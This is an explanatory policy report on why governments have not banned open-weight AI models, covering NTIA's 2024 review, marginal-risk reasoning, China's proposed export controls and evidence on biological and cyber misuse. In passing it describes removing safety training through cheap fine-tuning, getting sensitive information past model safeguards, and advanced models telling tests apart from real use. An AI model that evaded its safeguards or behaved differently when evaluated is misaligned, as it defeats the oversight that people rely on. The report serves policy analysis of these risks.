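# Why governments have declined blanket restrictions on open-weight AI models

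## What open-weight models are and what a blanket restriction would do

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. Anyone who has them can run the model without asking the developer and can change how it behaves. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay private, and outsiders can use the model only through a service that the developer or a licensed host runs. Critics have urged governments to forbid open release, mainly because a published model can help criminals as well as researchers and nobody can take it back. Most governments have declined, for reasons that include thin evidence of added harm, the value of outside inspection, competition, national independence and doubts that a ban would work.

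### Downloading a model and using one through a service

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. The developer runs enormous quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights until the outputs improve. The result is a set of files. Much of the policy problem arises because copying these files costs next to nothing.

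With a closed model, the user's question travels through a web page, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests, to the developer's servers, which compute an answer and send it back. Because every exchange passes through these servers, the developer can log requests, filter answers, suspend an account or replace a faulty model for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the files once and runs the model on other computers, and nothing needs to pass back to the developer.

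Regulators have begun to write this difference into rules. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI. According to the ministry's answers to questions about the proposal, transcribed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the controls would cover installing a restricted model on machines abroad but not answering foreign users' requests over an API.

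### What release changes

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reviewed open-weight models for the White House. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), lists three consequences of publishing model weights, and most later arguments about restriction rely on at least one of them.

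Users can alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. A clinic can tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a small language can adapt one that handles their language badly. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or fail at harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

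People also get around the safeguards on closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which Zhan and colleagues used to remove the protections of a closed model. The difference between open and closed models is therefore one of degree, but the developer of a closed model can find and fix these weaknesses.

Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot recall them, see what people do with them, or trace a harmful use back to a user. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could withdraw it. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone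 install it. Tse and colleagues observe that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never reverse the release. Copies can spread across borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

An open-weight model runs on machines that the user owns or rents. A hospital or a bank can therefore use it without sending confidential records to an outside company. For the same reason, no outside company can notice someone using it to plan a crime.

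This last consequence is weaker for the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, has at least 2 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). At one byte per weight, it needs at least two terabytes of memory, many times what a laptop has. Most people who want to run such a model will have to rent space in a commercial data centre. NTIA thought legal tools such as takedown requests might work better against large models for this reason, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. How long this holds depends on how quickly small models catch up with large ones.

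### Open weights, open source and the degrees between

Most open-weight models do not fully meet the usual definition of "open source", though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model published with its weights, training data, code and documentation on similar terms. Most developers publish the weights but keep the data and training code private. Some also restrict how the models may be used. Meta's Llama licences do this, and the code released with the Llama models can run them but cannot retrain them.

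There is no settled definition of an open-weight model. NTIA's February 2024 request for public comments, Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), acknowledged that neither "openness" nor "wide availability" had a clear meaning or a consensus behind it. The definition matters because a law that favours "open-source" models has to settle whether a model with public weights, secret data and a restrictive licence qualifies. Official usage also varies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, treats open-weight models as open source in the broad sense, while noting that their developers need not publish data or full code. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, rejects "open source" as misleading and describes a spectrum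 of openness instead.

Bengio and colleagues set that spectrum out in steps, with examples that were current in February 2026:

| Access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing: the developer keeps the model for itself | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Build the model's answers into other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
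| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with conditions | Study and rerun the training as well, within the licence | BigScience's BLOOM |

Dropping the conditions from the bottom row gives a fully open-source model.

Two arrangements fall between an API and public weights. Under structured access, a developer gives weights, or some other deep form of access, only to vetted people. University researchers, for example, might receive a model that the public cannot download. Under staged release, the developer widens access gradually and checks for problems before each step. With either arrangement the developer can still stop, which it cannot do after publishing the weights.

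Keeping a model's weights private does not completely prevent others from copying its abilities, however. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This requires only the outputs, which any paying customer of a closed model can collect, so some of a closed model's abilities may end up in someone else's open model.

### Blanket and targeted restrictions

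A blanket restriction forbids the release of open weights as a class, or requires a licence for it, regardless of what a particular model can do. Under the simplest version, a ban on publication, a company could sell access to its model but could not post the weights. A milder version would require a government licence for every release above a certain size, measured by the number of weights or the computing power used in training. In 2024, NTIA considered a range of such measures, from the most severe, keeping a model from the public entirely, even through an API, to lighter ones such as ordering hosting platforms not to carry certain weights or letting only approved people have them. The agency thought that limits on access would heavily burden the open-weight field and should require significant evidence of risk.

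Under a ban on publishing weights, all use of a model would go through its developer, who could monitor that use, patch the model and withdraw access. Outsiders could no longer alter the model freely or run it privately, unless the rule allowed structured access. Because a ban would not remove models already in circulation, it is most useful before a dangerous capability reaches an open model, and the time for imposing one is short. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the general gap at less than a year. By August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) was reporting that Britain's AI Security Institute had found the best open models trailed by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

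Licensing models by size is also a problem because size is a poor guide to danger. The US executive order that led to NTIA's review defined the models of concern partly by their having "at least tens of billions of parameters" (roughly, weights). Within months Meta released Llama 3 8B, which was below that threshold but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of tests. Some AI tools for biological design have only hundreds of millions of weights. A licence based on size alone would delay harmless large models and miss small ones that might be dangerous. NTIA accepted parameter counts as a first filter but wanted tests of actual capability as well.

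A targeted restriction applies to specific models, developers, capabilities, users or uses. For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from a commerce promotion centre in Shenzhen. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes another targeted restriction, a tiered system in which a risk assessment of each advanced model determines how openly its developer may release it. A government can also leave the weights unrestricted and intervene later, for instance by controlling the physical materials needed to make a weapon.

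Blanket and targeted restrictions can overlap. China's draft would require export licences for models trained on sensitive data if they have at least 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The weight count is a blanket criterion, while the performance ranking is closer to a targeted one. The draft also offers automatic licences for open-source releases, which makes it much milder than the licensing requirement alone suggests. It is not yet law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, still described it as a proposal, with comments having closed on 15 November. But one part already applies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies have had to register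 since the day of the announcement.

### What "declined" covers

Governments have declined blanket restrictions in quite different ways, some of which are much better evidence of their reasons than others.

The United States began with a nonbinding report. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the chapter of NTIA's 2024 review that weighs the options, recommended against restricting open weights. The report is valuable evidence of official thinking because it gives its reasons at length. NTIA left open the possibility of later restrictions, since it judged the evidence insufficient to show either that they were warranted or that they never would be.

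The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from some duties. Legislators had to decide who would qualify for the exemption and what its limits would be, and withdrawing it would take another law.

A government can also have the power to restrict open weights and not use it. NTIA thought existing US export-control law might already allow limits on weights, though it did not work through the legal question. The order of June 2026 suggests that officials believed their powers covered AI models. By 6 July, the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心) was reporting that the Commerce Department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. Officials who have such a power and do not use it on open weights have in a sense made a choice, but they can reverse it without asking a legislature.

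In August 2026 the White House decided to exempt open-weight models from a testing programme, according to unnamed sources. Because the programme was voluntary, the exemption does not rule out a later ban. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that some officials in Washington had considered restrictions, and Xinhua reported that models exempt at first might still face review if their abilities improved sharply.

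Many governments have done nothing about open-weight models. They may have concluded that open weights are safe enough, or they may equally have lacked staff or had more pressing business. Without a document explaining why they did not act, there is no way to tell, so their inaction should be treated as weak evidence that the case against restriction is sound.

The main documents and decisions, in order of date:

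- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order that commissions the US review of open weights.
- 30 July 2024: NTIA (2024) publishes the review and recommends monitoring without mandatory restrictions.
- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, with exemptions for some open-source models.
- 23 July 2025: the Trump administration backs open-weight models in its AI Action Plan.
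- 4 August 2026: the White House tells AI companies that open-weight models will be exempt from its voluntary testing programme.
- 16 October 2026: China proposes export controls on advanced AI, with automatic licences for open-source releases.

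## The 2024 US review: measuring added risk and choosing to monitor

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden asked for a report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models and for a recommended policy. NTIA received 332 public comments, held two public events, and published its report nine months after the order.

NTIA drew its findings largely from this feedback and from published research, so the evidence commenters tend to supply matters. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society organisations and government bodies cited more research and more law. This gives some reassurance that companies do not win consultations by overwhelming officials with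 technical material. However, earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

The order limited the review to what it called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that are good at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily become so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. NTIA used a minimum size of 10 billion parameters. That excluded the image generators that people use to make sexual pictures of children, or of adults without their consent, but NTIA discussed them anyway. It said little about models that escape human control, a risk it considered too speculative in 2024 to treat in depth.

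### The marginal-risk test

The question NTIA set itself was how much danger open release adds to what people can already do. It called this added danger marginal risk, and a risk had to meet three conditions to count:

1. It is greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them private.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall under the order.
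3. It comes from future releases, and exceeds the risk from weights that developers have already published.

Suppose a new open model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. If library textbooks explain it just as well, the risk does not meet the second condition. If the model fills gaps in the textbooks, but any paying customer of a closed model can get the same help, the risk does not meet the first. If closed models reliably refuse and users can remove the open model's refusals, the risk is marginal, unless last year's open model already gave the same help, in which case the risk does not meet the third.

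NTIA included the third condition because a restriction can do little about weights already in circulation. The condition matters mainly for policies that would restrict release. Likewise, NTIA did not count a benefit in favour of openness if closed models deliver it equally well. It wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits, and commenters generally agreed with the approach.

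The test came from academic work. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, had urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technologies, according to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned the idea into a procedure with six steps, which they published in the same week that NTIA opened its consultation. An analyst following it would:

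1. name the threat and the likely attacker;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. show what open models add;
5. ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps on defences matter because defences can reduce the risk a model adds. For example, a model that writes convincing phishing emails adds less risk if spam filters catch such emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

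Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study could still be right, but could not by itself show that open models increased the risk to society. They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because such tools had existed for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop and avoid the guardrails that a closed service would enforce. In 2024, the test therefore gave much stronger evidence against open models for a harm that was already happening than for the catastrophes that critics feared most.

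NTIA took its definition of societal risk from this paper almost word for word, but used the idea for more than Kapoor and colleagues had claimed for it. They warned that their framework could not settle release decisions alone, because it did not weigh risks against benefits and could not address dangers that nobody had yet thought of. NTIA assessed marginal benefits as well to deal with the first problem, and proposed monitoring to deal with the second.

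### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA compared three policies. One was restriction, which could mean outright bans, licences, export controls or compulsory staged release. The argument for it was that it might stop malicious users from adapting powerful models. For example, keeping the weights of a model trained on biological data private might keep biological weapons harder to design. Hostile states would also lose the chance to build on American models.

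NTIA thought that restricting open weights would have substantial drawbacks. Outsiders would find it harder to examine advanced models, and research on safety and bias could slow down. Investment and talented people might move to more permissive countries, which would strengthen competitors and leave the United States with less control over which weights were released. If other countries capable of building such models kept publishing them, the danger would remain despite US restrictions. A badly drawn rule could also miss some of the main risks. Some commenters raised constitutional objections. NTIA noted, however, that restrictions on particular classes of model might have smaller drawbacks than broad ones.

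Under the monitoring option, the government would keep testing models, gather information from developers and build up the staff needed to respond. This would give it more time and allow narrower interventions while researchers and companies kept using open weights. But monitoring would need expertise across many agencies, and compulsory reporting could burden small companies or expose trade secrets. NTIA also saw a risk that the government would spend a lot on monitoring without improving safety much.

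The last option was to leave open models alone or promote them, such as through subsidies and government purchasing. This would put the least regulatory burden on developers and probably help research and small businesses. NTIA's main objection was that it would leave the government less able to understand the risks as they developed. If a model made a new biological or cyber threat possible, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use that model.

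NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models. The government would leave open weights unrestricted "at this time" but keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. In the meantime, it would support openness, including through shared computing resources for researchers. NTIA thought the evidence did not settle whether to restrict open weights, and it could not say whether their marginal risks outweighed their marginal benefits.

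The publicity was more favorable to open weights than the review itself. NTIA's fact sheet presented the recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness", as quoted in FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*. People who cite the review as finding that open weights are safe are relying on this publicity, since the review did not reach that conclusion.

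NTIA's reasoning relied heavily on the models of mid-2024. It stated without qualification that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That looks overconfident, because on the same page it described the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines as unclear. The evidence also concerned models that developers had already released, while a restriction would mostly affect models that did not yet exist. NTIA admitted that its report offered relatively little insight into those future models, and it responded by setting up a process to provide some.

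### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet carry out this three-step process because it lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

The first step was to collect evidence. The government would encourage audits and disclosure and, where appropriate, compel them. It would do its own research, fund research by others and test leading closed models, because what closed models can do now is a fair guide to what open ones will do later. It would also keep a portfolio of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk the portfolio would contain:

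- one or more leading indicators, meaning measurements that give warning before the harm arrives;
- a threshold for each indicator;
- a set of possible responses.

An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on the outside world, or social, such as how easily people can buy a dangerous material.

In the second step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also track the policymaking runway, the head start that closed models have over open ones. If a closed model became able to write working cyberattacks in January and an open one did in September, the runway would be eight months. During that time officials would have to notice the capability, judge how dangerous it was, choose a response and put it into force. According to the notes to NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, commenters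 in 2024 mostly put the head start between six months and a year and a half, though Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

The third step was to act. NTIA thought the government should consider intervening when a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh[ed]" the marginal benefit. It expected that the most effective interventions would often be measures other than restricting models, such as controls on dangerous materials, better filters for phishing emails or stricter moderation of abusive images.

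### The weapons grid

An appendix shows how this might work for one risk: that AI increases the number of people able to make a weapon. NTIA used two indicators. One was how much specialised knowledge a person would still need when using the model. The other was how hard it would be to get the materials. Experts would estimate both, starting by trying to get dangerous help out of the most advanced open and closed models. They would then look up the possible responses in a grid:

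| Source of the materials | Average adult | Specialised bachelor's degree, or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
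| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting particular supplies. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data, such as biological or chemical data.

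NTIA gives the example of a person with a specialised master's degree who could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. In that case, NTIA recommends that the government consider restricting either the relevant class of models or the materials. The person needs both, so removing one might be enough. If the materials are already heavily regulated, NTIA recommends no action for a person with this training. But if a model is so helpful that an average adult could make the weapon, even heavy regulation of the materials is not enough, and the only response listed in the grid is to restrict models.

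The grid makes the policy much more concrete and shows that NTIA could describe circumstances in which it would restrict open weights. But no box requires action, and the agency in charge could decline to recommend any of the listed responses. Controls on fine-tuning apply only to closed models, so in the boxes that list three responses, an agency could pick one that does nothing about open weights. NTIA presented the grid as an illustration and left specialists to set the real thresholds.

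### Evidence that arrives too late

NTIA itself raised the objection that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models in question. Most research examined models that were already out, so this risk would remain unless research and monitoring improved.

The review's answer was to monitor closed models. If a dangerous capability usually appears behind an API first, the government gets a warning before anyone can download a model that has it. This is reasonable if the closed model does come first, tests detect the capability, and officials act before an open model with the same capability is released.

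The last of these looks the most doubtful. NTIA took nine months to produce a report with no legal force, which is longer than the recent British estimate of the total time available to prepare for cyber capabilities. A binding rule normally takes even longer because, as Tran and colleagues explain, a US agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before it can issue a final version. Export controls can move faster. Even so, a government that starts drafting only after a threshold is crossed will probably be too late, so it would need to have the rule ready in advance.

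Tse and colleagues point out that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A comparison made on the day of release also cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users keep fine-tuning the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues recommend setting explicit triggers for repeating the comparison and applying the most intensive checks to any open model that overtakes the closed ones. NTIA's early warning would fail in that case, because no closed model would have shown the capability first.

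### A baseline that keeps rising

Under the third condition, each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of small increases in risk can pass the test one at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the warning.

For example, suppose 1,000 people could make a certain weapon before any open model existed, and each new open model raises that number by 10%. Suppose also that the government restricts a model only if it raises the number by more than 15% over what earlier releases made possible.

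| Open release | People able to make the weapon | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | – | – |
| First | 1,100 | 10% | 10% |
| Third | 1,331 | 10% | 33% |
| Fifth | 1,611 | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 2,594 | 10% | 159% |

Every release passes, but after ten releases more than two and a half times as many people can make the weapon as before the first. A fixed ceiling of 1,500 people would have stopped the fifth release.

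The choice of baseline therefore matters, and developers do not agree on one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that AI companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes the use of marginal risk as widespread and inconsistent. Some companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their own protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, so one careless release could lower the standard for everybody.

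Some critics want to drop the concept of marginal risk altogether. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, compares AI developers to a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous for research and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that asking how much risk one more developer adds is an excuse for taking unacceptable risks.

This goes too far, at least as an argument about restrictions. In the invented example, blocking the tenth release would do nothing about the 2,358 people who could already make the weapon because of the first nine. A government deciding whether to block a particular model needs to know how much risk blocking it would prevent, which is the marginal risk. It needs to know the total risk when deciding whether to let the whole series continue. GovAI notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, which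 may explain why people use it even when they need absolute risk.

NTIA had part of an answer. It warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one, and it wanted the government to manage the risks of open and closed models alike. Its weapons grid was more useful because it has fixed columns for who can make a weapon with AI's help, however little the latest model added. A series of modest releases would therefore still move the result from the doctorate column towards the average adult. But NTIA also made action depend on marginal risks substantially outweighing marginal benefits, and never explained what should happen if the grid supported a restriction while the latest model had added almost nothing.

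### Who has to prove what

The evidence was inconclusive in both directions, so the result depended on NTIA's default, which was to let developers publish unless there was significant evidence of risk. If it had instead required developers to show that a model was safe before publishing it, the same evidence would have led to restrictions.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments systematically neglect some risks when they set too high a standard of evidence. They note that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. Wrongly allowing a release is also harder to correct than wrongly blocking one, because a release cannot be undone.

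The opposite default, requiring developers to prove that their models are safe, also has a serious problem. Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as quoted by Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. If so, no developer of a capable model could meet the requirement, and a licensing system based on it would amount to a ban.

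NTIA defended its default by arguing that prohibiting releases would cut off the evidence needed to judge them, since researchers, regulators and companies learn about the technology by using it. This argument is fair for moderately capable models but much weaker for a model whose first misuse might be catastrophic. For such a model, structured access for vetted researchers would yield much of the same knowledge. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers something of a middle way, advising governments and developers to set "good, not perfect" thresholds early, with a margin of safety for what nobody can yet measure.

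The two sides disagree about defaults, but both start by gathering information. Casper and colleagues want regulation to aim first at finding, studying and debating the risks, and NTIA's first step was to collect evidence, by compulsion if appropriate. Letting releases continue while the government looks for danger is defensible, but it is much harder to defend if the government does not look or has not decided how it would respond to what it finds.

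### What became of the plan

NTIA's recommendations were nonbinding. On 20 January 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its report, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had called for them.

US agencies do not seem to have carried out the part of the plan that mattered most for restrictions. None appears to have published the portfolio of indicators and thresholds that NTIA described, or a real version of the weapons grid. Raman and colleagues mention a related national security memorandum, issued in October 2024 before the revocation, that told agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI applications, but it concerned the use of AI and not the publication of weights. In June 2026 Zhang found that governments had recognised restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but had no clear mechanism for deciding when to use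 it.

The testing continued under a renamed body. NTIA had expected much of it to come from the AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from using national security to justify regulation, but the centre's main work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI tests advanced models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 put it in charge of evaluations related to national security.

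Tom's Hardware reported that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and that Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test models before release. This testing is close to the early warning NTIA wanted, because a dangerous capability would normally appear first in the most advanced closed models. However, the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

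CAISI's work on open-weight models has come largely after their release. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that in February 2026 NIST looked for companies that could quickly get newly released open-weight models running so that CAISI could evaluate them. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to be about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But there is no published threshold to compare that estimate with, so it does not trigger any action.

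So the government has kept some of the first step and parts of the second, and has no apparent way to carry out the third. Even the first step has large gaps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, which is the question NTIA started with. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

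## The evidence on misuse and how it has changed since 2024

NTIA chose to monitor because it judged that no model in mid-2024 gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did, and that the cyber risk from open weights was unclear. The cyber judgement is out of date. By the summer of 2026, one open model could sometimes attack a simulated company network from start to finish without human help. The weapons judgement is harder to assess. Models now give beginners much better written answers than a search engine does, but there is still little evidence that they can enable a beginner to complete the laboratory work.

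### Biological weapons

NTIA thought that knowing how to design a weapon might not be the hardest part of making one, because producing the pathogen, toxin or chemical still takes expertise and laboratory equipment. The agency expected the risk to grow if developers trained models on confidential or specially selected weapons data, or if models became much better at multi-step reasoning, which has since improved greatly.

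The research available in 2024 mostly supported NTIA's position. In a RAND study published that January, some teams planned biological attacks with a language model and others without one, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

By 2025, several developers of closed models had added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developers had not established that the models would give such help, but they were far less confident than NTIA was in 2024 that the models would not. The report also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments.

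Two experiments published in 2026 directly measured how much language models help, and their results differ. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. They worked at a computer on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the problem sets, scores were also available for experts using only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. About 90% of the novices with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards.

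*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet-only group. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

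This is the best evidence that physical work remains the bottleneck, but it is not strong evidence that models add nothing, since the range includes success more than doubling. The trial took place in the summer of 2025. If open models trail closed ones by about half a year, anyone can now download a better model than the participants had, and a repeat of the trial might produce a different result.

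Unlike those two experiments, OpenAI's tests of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, set out to compare an open model with a closed one. OpenAI ran them before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another on hacking contests. Both performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk. In biology, gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable than other open models, but it was not a substantial advance.

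The design is much better than testing a model as shipped, because a determined attacker would modify it first. But the reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and added extra protections. OpenAI's 2025 result therefore cannot be used to show that the open models of 2026 are safe. CAISI's finding does not show that DeepSeek's model is dangerous, however, because overall ability is not the same as skill with pathogens.

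CAISI has published little on biology. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore some evidence about the model's safeguards, but very little about how useful the model would be to someone making a weapon. A test of that usefulness matters more to policy than any other, and the evidence for or against restriction will stay weak until somebody publishes one.

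### Cyberattacks

In 2024, there were good reasons to doubt that open models would change much for hackers. NTIA thought many attackers might not bother to replace methods that already worked. It expected open models to help attackers most, in the near term, with phishing and similar deception. However, it cited a case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details.

Governments have since tested open models on much harder work. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks. A data analyst could manage the easiest, while the hardest need more than ten years' experience in security. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

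AISI also tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker who already has access must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

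UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. That is a serious capability, but the simulated network used in the test was easier to attack than most real targets. Nobody defended it, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers made sure that a route through it existed.

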